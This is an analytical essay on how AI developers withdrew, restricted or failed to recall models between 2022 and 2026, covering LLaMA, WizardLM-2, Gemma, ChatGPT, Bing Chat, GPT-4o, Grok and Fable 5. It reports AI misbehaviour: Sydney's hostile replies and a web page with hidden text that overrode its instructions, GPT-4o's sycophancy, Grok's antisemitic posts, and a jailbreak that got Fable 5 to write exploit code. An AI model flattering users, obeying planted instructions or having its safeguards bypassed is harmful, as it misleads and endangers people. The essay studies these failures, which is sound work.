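A restricted release depends on every recipient keeping the file private. If each recipient independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with 100 recipients, 63% with 1,000, and over 99% with 5,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but the risk grows with the number of recipients whatever the true figure is. Someone could also steal the file from a recipient.

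After the first leak, vetting everyone else no longer protects the model file. Anyone who downloads it can give others an identical copy. Unlike a leaked document, which can go out of date, the model keeps working as well as it did on the first day.

Approval also could not ensure that recipients behaved well. *Runaway LLaMA* describes how Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who used 4chan, built a chatbot from LLaMA and put it on the chat service Discord. Users got it to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had obtained the model legitimately.

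In June 2023 US senators Hawley and Blumenthal asked Meta how many researchers it had approved to use LLaMA and how it had vetted them (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). They wrote that the model had appeared online "regrettably, but predictably". They pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a note asking for money while pretending to be someone's son, whereas LLaMA wrote it. LLaMA was a base model, so nobody had trained it to refuse. Users could add that training to their own copies, but swindlers had no reason to.

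The senators also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own computers. This would have kept the weights in one place and allowed Meta to cut off anyone who misused the model. Researchers would have lost the freedom to examine the model's internals and retrain it without permission, which was much of LLaMA's appeal. In July 2023 Meta instead released the weights of Llama 2 for commercial use.

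### WizardLM-2 and the missed test

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, a language model made by further training Mixtral 8x22B, a model from the French company Mistral AI. Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2 from GitHub and Hugging Face a few hours later, without any public outcry.

The team explained why in a post dated 16 April, which Android Authority reproduces. They said they had "accidentally missed an item required in the model release process". The item was toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces abuse, threats and similar text. They added that they had not released a model for months and were unfamiliar with the new process, and that they were now completing the test "quickly".

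According to a report by The Information, quoted on Slashdot, Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication. The board tested, among other things, whether a model could create violent or disturbing content. The Information dates the release to Tuesday 16 April, while OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, dates the announcement to Monday. The team worked in China, so the time difference may explain the discrepancy.

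Several people who had already downloaded WizardLM-2 reposted it on the same two sites. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that the model "effectively can never be removed from the internet". OctoAI wrote that the withdrawal increased interest in the model, because people on Reddit assumed it was toxic and wanted it for that reason.

WizardLM-2 may not have been very toxic. OctoAI had a testing company, Vijil, give the model 9,900 provocative prompts. Its average pass rate across nine categories of prompt was 98.3%, compared with 89.5% for the original Mixtral 8x22B. The difference was largest for prompts meant to produce insults, at 96.5% and 75.6%. WizardLM-2 did worse in only one category, deliberate attacks, where it failed 2 of 50 prompts and the original failed none.

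OctoAI also gives a score of 92.9% for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older model that Mistral had trained to follow instructions. This seems to be a mistake, since the model's listed scores in the nine categories average 98.5%. WizardLM-2 was therefore about as good as the older model. OctoAI was offering WizardLM-2 to its own customers, so it had an interest in a good result. Microsoft's board might also have tested for other things.

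Still, if the result is roughly right, Microsoft withdrew a model that was less abusive than the one it was built on, which anyone could still download from Mistral. But the company had a good reason for its rule. A host that forgets a test can take the service down until it has run the test, whereas the WizardLM team could not recall copies people had already downloaded if its late test found a fault.

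### Gemma's removal from AI Studio

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models. People could also try the models in AI Studio, a Google website for software developers, until 31 October 2025, when Google removed them from the site after a complaint from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee.

In a letter to Google's chief executive dated 30 October, Blackburn (2025) wrote that someone had asked Gemma whether she had ever been accused of rape. Gemma produced a story about a state trooper and a 1987 election campaign, with links to supposed news articles. There had been no such accusation, the trooper did not exist, and the campaign had taken place in 1998. The links led to error pages or unrelated articles. At a Senate hearing the day before, Blackburn had raised a similar false claim about the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. A Google executive had answered that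 such hallucinations were a known problem and that the company was working hard to reduce them.

*Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* (Whitwam, 2025) reports that Blackburn published the letter only hours before Google announced the removal. Google did not mention her. It said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, and VentureBeat quotes the company as saying "we never intended this to be a consumer tool or model". Users of AI Studio had to confirm they were developers, but this evidently did not keep other people out.

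Developers could still download Gemma or use it through Google's API, which lets their software send text to a model on Google's computers and receive the reply.

| | Galactica, November 2022 | Gemma, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company closed | The model's public website | Access through AI Studio |
| Intended users | Anyone with a scientific question | Software developers |
| Main complaint | Invented papers and false science | An invented crime |
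| Most prominent critics | Scientists | A senator |
| Reason given at the time | None | Non-developers were asking factual questions |
| Still available from the company | Weights and code | Weights and the API |

The last row shows that Google withdrew less than Meta had. Meta stopped running Galactica for the public altogether, and then had no way to control the model. Google chose to keep running Gemma for developers, though it could have switched that service off too. Google's partial withdrawal kept curious members of the public away from a model that did not suit them, but did not change anyone else's access.

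Blackburn objected to this in a second letter on 19 November 2025, writing that developers had already put Gemma into hundreds of applications and that the model "has not been contained". She called on Google to "shut your AI models down completely until you can control them". She was right that removing Gemma from AI Studio did nothing about the copies developers already had. But the shutdown she demanded would not affect those copies either, because Google can shut down only the models it runs itself.

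Senator Blackburn also noted that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, did not invent a crime when asked the same question, and argued that Google therefore knew how to prevent such answers. Castro, in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI*, replies that the false answer came only from the smallest version of Gemma 3, which has one billion weights, and not from the larger versions or earlier generations. A model that small can run on a phone but stores far fewer facts, and Castro considers it unreasonable to expect accuracy from it.

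This explains why the small model contained so little information about Blackburn, but Google could still have trained it to decline questions about crimes by named people. A developer building a customer service chatbot on Gemma would have little need for it to answer such questions.

Castro has better answers to two of Blackburn's other claims. She had called the error part of a pattern of bias against conservatives, but he writes that the model gave nearly identical replies about several Democratic senators. She had also said that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model. Castro points out that this figure counts every download of every Gemma version, not people.

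Whitwam suspected that a supporter or a member of Blackburn's staff was trying to get the model to produce a libel, since few people would use AI Studio to check a senator's past. He had no direct evidence, and Blackburn did not say in her letter who typed the question. Even if he is right, the question was short and contained no trick, and a voter could have asked it in any application that ran the same small model.

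### The case for copies that nobody can recall

Defenders of published weights see their permanence as an advantage, arguing in part that outsiders can find faults that a developer has missed or would prefer not to discuss. Fortune (2023) described this hope after the LLaMA leak, and the critics' reply that open access also makes it easier for bad actors to manipulate a model. Hawley and Blumenthal criticized Meta but accepted that a full copy allows research that a closed system does not, and that closed systems could leave the technology in the hands of a few companies.

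Published weights let outsiders test a model after its developer withdraws it. OctoAI could test WizardLM-2 after Microsoft had deleted it. Anyone who doubts Castro's claim about the small Gemma model can download every version and ask the same question, even though Google has removed them from AI Studio. Nobody can test Tay this way, which is why people still disagree about how it worked.

Copies also protect users from losing a model they depend on. Meta cannot switch off a copy of Galactica that a laboratory has spent a year training on molecules. VentureBeat drew this lesson from Gemma's removal, because Google did not say whether developers would keep the projects they had built with it in AI Studio. The article advised companies to save their work before a model disappears, and warned that politicians could use a model's faults as leverage over its maker.

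Someone who holds a model's weights can sometimes improve the model as well. Many people who first tried LLaMA thought its writing was poor. shawwn found that Meta's accompanying software used bad settings, including a temperature he considered too high and no repetition penalty. Changing them made the writing much better, and he shared his corrections so other users did not need to wait for Meta.

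He also argued that the benefits of the leak would outweigh the harm, because misusing a language model takes talent, dedication and time, which "bad actors tend not to have". This was a reasonable view of LLaMA in March 2023, when getting good text out of the model took some expertise. But the argument depends on the model being weak or awkward to use, because an attacker needs much less skill and effort when the model can do most of the work of an attack.

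A developer that publishes weights has to guard against this before release. For example, it can leave texts about cyberattacks out of the training data. This omission carries over to every copy of the model, unlike a filter on a website. But anyone who has the weights, suitable hardware and a collection of such texts can still train the model on those texts, as Lin and colleagues trained Galactica on geoscience.

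The known evidence on Galactica favours the defenders. The people who have reported using its weights are mostly chemists and other scientists, and they have done useful work with them. This evidence is one-sided, since someone who used a copy to fabricate papers would not publish the method.

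## Hosted chatbots from 2022 to 2026: kept, restricted, rolled back or withdrawn

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, thirteen days after Meta closed the Galactica demonstration. ChatGPT had Galactica's main fault, and OpenAI (2022) admitted in its launch post that it sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, it made all the same kinds of mistakes as earlier models. Yet OpenAI has never withdrawn ChatGPT over this fault. VentureBeat reports that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months, and 100 million weekly users a year after the launch.

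### Why ChatGPT survived

OpenAI said the false answers were hard to fix. The stage of training that rewards good answers has no source of truth to check them against. Training the model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it could have answered correctly. A model trained to imitate people may also learn to sound as sure as they do without having the knowledge they write from.

So OpenAI released the model with the fault and asked the public to report problems. It particularly wanted reports of harmful answers that came up in non-adversarial use. Galactica's team had also opened its demonstration to learn from users.

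The outcomes may have differed because Galactica was a base model, while OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation. The training used conversations in which people had written both sides, and people's rankings of alternative replies. In the launch post, OpenAI compared two models' answers to a question about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, while InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, wrote that he was very excited to be there. The request for the benefits of eating crushed glass also rested on a false assumption, and a model that challenges such assumptions produces fewer absurd answers for critics to screenshot.

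However, OpenAI chose that example. InstructGPT had also learned to follow instructions, so this kind of training does not guarantee a sensible answer. It also did not eliminate the false but plausible text that worried Michael Black. Galactica's research lead, Ross Taylor, told Lambert he was "not too sure" that training on human feedback would have helped his model.

The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote in December 2022 that people were amazed mainly by ChatGPT's chat interface, and that its text was about as good as what OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models had been producing since early that year. The comparison is useful because the company was the same and the text quality was similar, but the reception was very different. ChatGPT was also free, though, which must have contributed.

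The chat format probably also made errors easier to forgive. Someone who doubts an answer in a chat can object or ask again, whereas Galactica's website produced a finished article with references. Many people also used ChatGPT for things they could check themselves, such as a joke or a draft email. Taylor thought that a language model gives up some accuracy to gain the ability to combine ideas, while people searching for information mostly want accuracy. Galactica's team had made this trade-off in a tool for scientists, who had more reason than most people to object to it.

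Expectations for ChatGPT were also different. OpenAI called it a "research preview", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned people not to use it for important things. According to a report that Willison (2023) quotes, the launch was so low-key that many employees did not notice it. Some of the others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and it had a million users within five days.

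The companies' promises may explain better than warnings alone why Meta withdrew Galactica and OpenAI kept ChatGPT open. Galactica's site carried four disclaimers, but Yann LeCun had announced that it would write a paper with relevant references, and scientists tested that claim. Low expectations can explain only ChatGPT's first weeks, though, because OpenAI kept it open even after a very large audience had come to expect a great deal from it.

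Taylor blamed Meta's reputation. He told Lambert that people still associated the company with the 2016 US election, and that the language model revolution "was never going to start at a big tech company". This is hard to test with one launch from each company, but a partial test came ten weeks later, when Microsoft released a chatbot that behaved much worse than ChatGPT.

OpenAI also had more to lose by withdrawing ChatGPT than Meta did by withdrawing Galactica. Language models were OpenAI's main business, and ChatGPT had a million users after five days. At Meta, language models were one small team's project. This explanation is at least as plausible as the others, but nobody can separate their effects because all these differences were present at once.

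### Bing Chat and the five-turn limit

Several later operators did restrict or withdraw a hosted chatbot or model. The episodes below involve Bing Chat, GPT-4o (twice), the chatbot Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Anthropic's model Fable 5.

| Episode | Who decided | Time to action | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Microsoft | 10 days after launch | Longer conversations, gradually |
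| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | 4 days after the release began | The previous version |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI | 16 hours after a faulty update | Replies under new instructions |
| GPT-4o removal, August 2025 | OpenAI | 3 days until it changed its mind | GPT-4o for paying users, until February 2026 |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | US government | 3 days after launch | The model with a stricter filter |

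On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a chatbot added to its search engine, to people on a waiting list. It ran on a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced. Within days, users were publishing hostile replies from the chatbot, in which it often called itself Sydney, an internal code name. When a user who had published its hidden instructions asked what it thought of him, it described him as a threat. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, it wrote that it loved him and that he did not love his wife.

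Some of these people were trying to make the chatbot misbehave. Getting it to reveal its instructions, for example, takes deliberate effort. But Microsoft released the chatbot even though people who used a test version had already complained, and some had described its behaviour on the company's support forum in November 2022.

Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five messages from the user and five replies. It also made the chatbot end any conversation in which the user asked about its feelings. Microsoft said that long sessions could "confuse" the model.

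This is plausible, because after two hours the model is mostly continuing an odd conversation that it helped to write. A limit of five turns keeps the conversation short. It also prevents normal long conversations, and many users complained that the chatbot had become useless. Microsoft later raised the limit in steps, eventually to 30.

The limit did Microsoft far less harm than closing the service would have done, and it countered the behaviour that had attracted most attention, but it could not guarantee a civil reply on the first turn. Some users also found ways to bring Sydney back. One built a web page with hidden text that replaced Microsoft's instructions when Bing Chat read the page.

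Sydney also outlasted the service, and Microsoft could not control this. In August 2024 a user showed that the base version of Llama 3.1, whose weights Meta had published, could imitate Sydney in a rant about Roose. It could probably do this because its training text included transcripts and articles about Sydney.

Bing Chat counts against Taylor's theory about reputations. Microsoft was a very large company that had already failed publicly with Tay, yet it kept Bing Chat available despite the criticism. But Microsoft did not have Meta's history of political controversy. ChatGPT's popularity had also shown strong demand for such a product by then, so Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to repair the chatbot without taking it offline.

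### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

When a GPT-4o update went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI could restore an earlier version rather than only restrict the model. The updated model was sycophantic, a term that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for AI models that "single-mindedly" pursue human approval. It flattered people and could also fuel their anger.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May added that the update had combined several changes meant to make better use of users' ratings, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

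An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer gets 8 points on the main signal and 4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4. This can happen without anyone deliberately rewarding flattery, even though the main signal still gives the frank answer a higher score.

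Before the launch, the model had generally done well on standard tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and in a trial with a small number of users. The expert testers who had misgivings did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned with the model's tone and style.

OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch an update measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were poorly suited to catching a fault that appeared when ordinary people asked for advice.

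Another weakness of the trial was that OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating it had just used to train the model. If flattery earns more approval, it will improve both the training score and the trial result, even in a larger trial.

However, a harm that is too rare to stand out in a trial can still affect many people after a full release. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If, hypothetically, the update had led one in every 10,000 users to have a seriously harmful conversation in a week, that would have been 50,000 people, while a trial with 10,000 people would probably have turned up only one or two. OpenAI did not give the size of its trial.

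OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, started the rollback four days later and finished it the next day. It spent most of those five days finding out that something was wrong, including a weekend watching how people used the model.

The rollback returned all users to the old model, but it could not undo decisions they had made on the withdrawn version's advice. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when user figures looked good. It added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also admitted that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

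### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without warning. The company removed them because it wanted people to use the new model, not because of a fault.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some people complained because they had built their work around a particular model, while others wrote about GPT-4o as if they had lost a friend. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. On Sunday Altman announced that GPT-4o would return. He said that some people were more strongly attached to particular models than they had been to earlier kinds of technology, and that removing the old models so suddenly had been a mistake.

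OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, then removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. It did not reverse the second removal, despite protests from users. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* reports a petition with more than 20,000 signatures. Users in China, who reach ChatGPT through VPNs because the country blocks it, organised their own protests, and some people reportedly wrote to OpenAI's investors.

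National Herald reported both that developers were about to lose GPT-4o and that they would keep it, probably because OpenAI offered two versions. Developers could keep using the basic version but not GPT-4o-latest, which many devoted users preferred.

The best evidence of attachment to GPT-4o comes from Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, who analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X (formerly Twitter) from the first attempt to remove the model. More than a third of the posts treated GPT-4o as more than a tool, and over a fifth called it a companion. Lai studied people who were protesting, so her results don't show how many users felt the same way. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so 20,000 signatures would be one for every 35,000 users.

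Protests by a small, determined group appear to have changed OpenAI's plans and kept GPT-4o available for another six months. Some people protested because they were attached to the model, and others because their work depended on the old models. Advance notice might have helped the second group more than the first. Anthropic had given people about two months to stop using three of its Claude 3 models, and some 200 people still held a mock funeral in San Francisco.

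Platformer recommended that companies give at least several months' notice before withdrawing a model, unless it poses a risk of catastrophic harm. The decision is harder when the fault is less serious. People praised GPT-4o for its warmth, but a few months earlier a sycophantic update from OpenAI had pushed the model towards excessive warmth. If a company corrects such a fault, some of the people most affected by it may want the old behavior back.

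### Grok and the return of "MechaHitler"

Grok replies publicly to people on X, much as Tay did on Twitter. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that in some cases no one had asked for such remarks.

xAI published an explanation late on the following Friday. It had changed some of Grok's code at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, and the change had accidentally brought back old instructions. They were live for 16 hours, about as long as Tay had been on Twitter, until xAI disabled the chatbot's replies. That puts the shutdown at about 3 pm Pacific on 8 July. The company said it had noticed the bad replies that morning, so Grok must have gone on posting for at least three hours while engineers looked for the cause.

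They found it by removing or changing parts of the instructions and checking how the replies changed. The lines responsible included a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who were "politically correct". They also included instructions to understand the tone and language of a post and reflect them in the reply, and to write engaging replies that sounded human.

These instructions worked badly together on X, where Grok replies in threads that other people have written. If a thread was already hateful, the instruction to reflect its tone made another hateful post more likely. A troll could exploit this by posting abuse and then asking Grok to reply, but a user who joined someone else's argument could get the same result.

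Musk said at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and open to manipulation. This was accurate but incomplete, because xAI had instructed Grok to comply. Microsoft's account of the attack on Tay was incomplete in a similar way. xAI was more specific than Microsoft and published Grok's new instructions, but outsiders still have only xAI's account of how the old ones got back into the system.

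Grok soon resumed posting, and some users called for the return of MechaHitler. xAI's newly released model, Grok 4, was already giving that name when people asked for its surname. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI explained on 15 July that the model had no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme that called it MechaHitler.

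This is xAI's account, and The Decoder treats it as a claim. It is believable because independent testers had already seen Grok 4 search X for Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. But the search found other people's jokes about the posts, and nothing in xAI's explanation suggests that Grok 4 read the original posts, so deleting them all might not have prevented this.

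The old output got into the new model's answers through web search, which puts pages into the conversation for the model to continue from like any other text. This required no learning from users and no change to the model's weights. Sydney's behaviour reached Llama 3.1 more slowly, probably through its training text. In both cases, publicity spread the behaviour further after the original operator had already acted against it.

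xAI responded by instructing Grok 4 to give its own analysis and not rely on the stated beliefs of "past Grok", Musk or the company. This could stop the model from adopting the name, but it left the meme where the next model could find it. Instructions also varied between versions. After the antisemitic posts xAI had removed Grok 3's permission to make "politically incorrect" statements, but The Decoder found a similar permission in Grok 4's instructions, limited to well-supported statements.

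### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 a government forced the withdrawal of a hosted model. Google had earlier removed Gemma from one of its websites after a senator complained, but the senator had no power to order the removal.

Anthropic released two versions of one model on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations to help them defend computer systems. It released Fable 5, which it described as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available, to the public with much stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked users' requests and the model's replies, and blocked anything that looked like help with a cyberattack.

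On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned the government about the model. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They had used it to get Fable 5 to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that night or the next morning.

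Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to do so, but did not give details of the threat. Anthropic did not comply. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at President Trump's direction. A letter imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 pm.

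The controls formally applied only to foreign nationals, but these included people inside the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. When Amodei called back to say that the order meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official.

Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The requests stopped working at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, and he received an error message with an instruction to use an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 had been available to the public for just over three days.

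### The dispute over Amazon's report

Anthropic objected the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to withdraw a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry.

Many security experts defended Anthropic's banned model. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) describes an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief. More than 40 people had signed it by Sunday and nearly 150 by Tuesday. The signatories argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could do the same thing. Katie Moussouris, who heads a security company and had read Amazon's report, said its researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. To repair a flaw, defenders have to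 find it and understand how someone could use it.

Anthropic later tested older and rival models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of the company's least capable models. The company had an obvious interest in this result and had shown Moussouris the report. But the experts came from many organisations, and anyone with the report could have repeated the test.

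The government's worry was still reasonable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, so only the safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. A bypass that would be trivial in a weaker model could be the first sign of a more serious flaw in this one's safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models did not worry the government because they had not reached Mythos's level.

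Anthropic replied that Amazon's method had not unlocked anything dangerous. It had deliberately set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and it said the method had only got requests within that margin past them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. The disagreement was about how much one small failure reveals about the chance of a large one, and Amazon's report could not settle that.

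The government also criticised the company's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to the company said Anthropic had warned officials several times about the launch date and they had not objected.

### What users lost and what came back

Anthropic's other models stayed online, and Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. They had had little time to grow as attached to it as users had to GPT-4o. Foreign customers and the company's many foreign-born employees could not use the new models, even if their countries were friendly to the US.

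Security teams complained most. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that they feared developers would now remove abilities that defenders need, to avoid similar treatment. The immediate loss was probably greater for organisations that had Mythos 5 than for those that had Fable 5, because Mythos 5 could do work that Fable 5 refused. Fable 5's safeguards were so strict that security experts joked about them on launch day.

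Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. A US official said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged the company's first changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

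Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the interruption at two weeks, while Axios wrote of a 20-day showdown. Measured from Willison's failed greeting to 1 July, the interruption lasted between 18 and 19 days.

The restored model was slightly less useful. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier wrongly flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also planned to move Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions to paid credits after 7 July, but postponed the change until 12 July after a backlash from subscribers, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).

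The order also had effects that outlasted it. Anthropic promised the government earlier pre-release access to powerful models and their safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Ratings would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on at least the first criterion.

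Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. When Fable 5 returned, OpenAI was still holding daily technical discussions about the GPT-5.6 release and had not been able to follow the talks between Anthropic and the White House.

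## How far two withdrawals are evidence about hostile users and reversible launches

Tay and Galactica are limited evidence that the public will find a fault within hours, whatever the developer has tested, or that a company can easily undo a launch that goes wrong. They are only two cases, and they were unusual in ways that affect both conclusions.

### The claim that a hostile public out-tests the developer

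Chirag Shah, one of Galactica's critics in 2022, stated the first lesson in *Ship It, Then Apologize* (2026). He wrote that "an adversarial public internet probes systems faster than internal testing ever will". Tay and Galactica support this as a general rule only if four things are true:

1. Microsoft and Meta tested their systems before launch.
2. Outsiders quickly found serious faults that the tests had missed.
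3. They found the faults because they were trying to make the systems fail.
4. Other open launches will attract similar people.

Tay fits the first two premises fairly well. Microsoft said it had tested Tay extensively, but the tests did not prevent users from abusing "repeat after me". Galactica fits less well, because its developers already knew its main fault. They had reported in their paper how often it got citations wrong, and had warned on their website about hallucinations. Critics showed how convincing the false text was and how little the warnings helped. Meta made an error of judgement that more testing might not have corrected. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite the misgivings of some expert testers.

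Even with Tay, the public was not an especially clever tester. If Tay posted at its average rate all day, it had posted nearly 70,000 times before a Twitter user came across the command by accident. The true figure may be lower, since traffic probably grew in the evening. A crowd's advantage is that it tries a huge number of things, including some the developer's own testers would never think of. But a developer looking for a specific harm can search far more efficiently, and here two messages would have been enough to find it.

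The premise about hostile users is weaker still, because of Tay, Galactica, ChatGPT and Fable 5, only Tay failed mainly because people wanted it to cause offence. Michael Black and other scientists found Galactica's errors by asking about their own subjects. ChatGPT gave ordinary users flattery when they asked for advice. The method of getting past Fable 5's safeguards came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors.

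Broadening "adversarial" to include anyone who checks a company's claims would make the premise fit Black, but it would also include careful customers, so the claim would no longer be about hostile users. It would also suggest a different remedy. A developer worried about trolls should limit what one user can make the system publish, while one worried about false answers should ask experts to use the system normally, which Meta could have done with a few dozen scientists.

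### XiaoIce as a counterexample

Microsoft's Chinese chatbot XiaoIce is evidence that not every open launch ends like Tay's. In March 2016, when XiaoIce had been public for almost two years, Motherboard wrote that it had never received the kind of abuse that plagued Tay. Its audience kept growing, and *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and Gao, 2018) reports more than 660 million users since 2014, with an average of 23 conversational turns per session. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) lists versions in Japan, India and Indonesia, and one released in the US in 2016, which must be Tay or its successor, Zo.

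The design may be part of the explanation. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) quotes XiaoIce's designers, who said they had carefully cleaned the databases behind its replies and used a hand-written response to avoid offensive ones. Microsoft also said it had cleaned and filtered Tay's data, so outsiders cannot tell how much difference this made. XiaoIce's conversations were also less public than Tay's.

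XiaoIce talked to millions of people for almost two years without a known disaster on Tay's scale, which suggests that hostile users do not defeat every public chatbot. It does not prove that they are harmless. The user numbers come from Microsoft's own staff and do not measure how often XiaoIce said something offensive. An embarrassing reply in a Chinese messaging app was also less likely than a tweet to reach the English-language press.

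### The missing denominator

Estimating how often open launches fail requires knowing how many systems companies launched and how many they had to withdraw. Incident databases, which collect reports of harm involving AI, can list some of the withdrawals, but they do not list the chatbots that opened to the public and caused no trouble.

Even their count of failures is incomplete. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to be counted. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise it as an AI failure. A record of it must survive and reach someone who reports it. The report must then be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope.

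The biases at these stages multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a dramatic public failure has a 90% chance of passing each filter and a quiet one has a 50% chance. The database would include 53% of the dramatic failures and 1.6% of the quiet ones, so a dramatic failure would be 34 times as likely to appear. Tay had most of the features that the paper associates with inclusion. Its failure was sudden, dramatic and novel, and it was a consumer product that was unmistakably an AI system.

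*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that the databases rely on media coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The number of articles filed under an incident is also not a good measure of its importance. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single prolific contributor often submits many of the articles. One such contributor described stopping when new articles added nothing interesting or when time ran out.

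The databases are also poor evidence about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they lack activity logs and details of the systems involved. It gives the example of a 2016 entry about a chatbot, presumably Tay, in which a classifier attributed the offensive remarks to "distributional bias", meaning skewed data. That is one of the competing explanations for Tay's behavior, and only Microsoft has the logs that could show which is right. A count of attacks by hostile users based on such labels would therefore rest on guesses.

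Another bias affects the comparison between developers and the public. When a developer finds a fault in time and repairs or drops the system, outsiders usually hear nothing. The public record therefore consists mostly of cases in which internal testing failed or the company ignored it, and anyone who studies only those cases will underestimate how often internal testing works. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, note how little anyone can see of decisions made before deployment. They had to survey practitioners as well as search an incident database, and found that organisations often abandon AI systems for reasons unrelated to ethics, such as cost or poor data.

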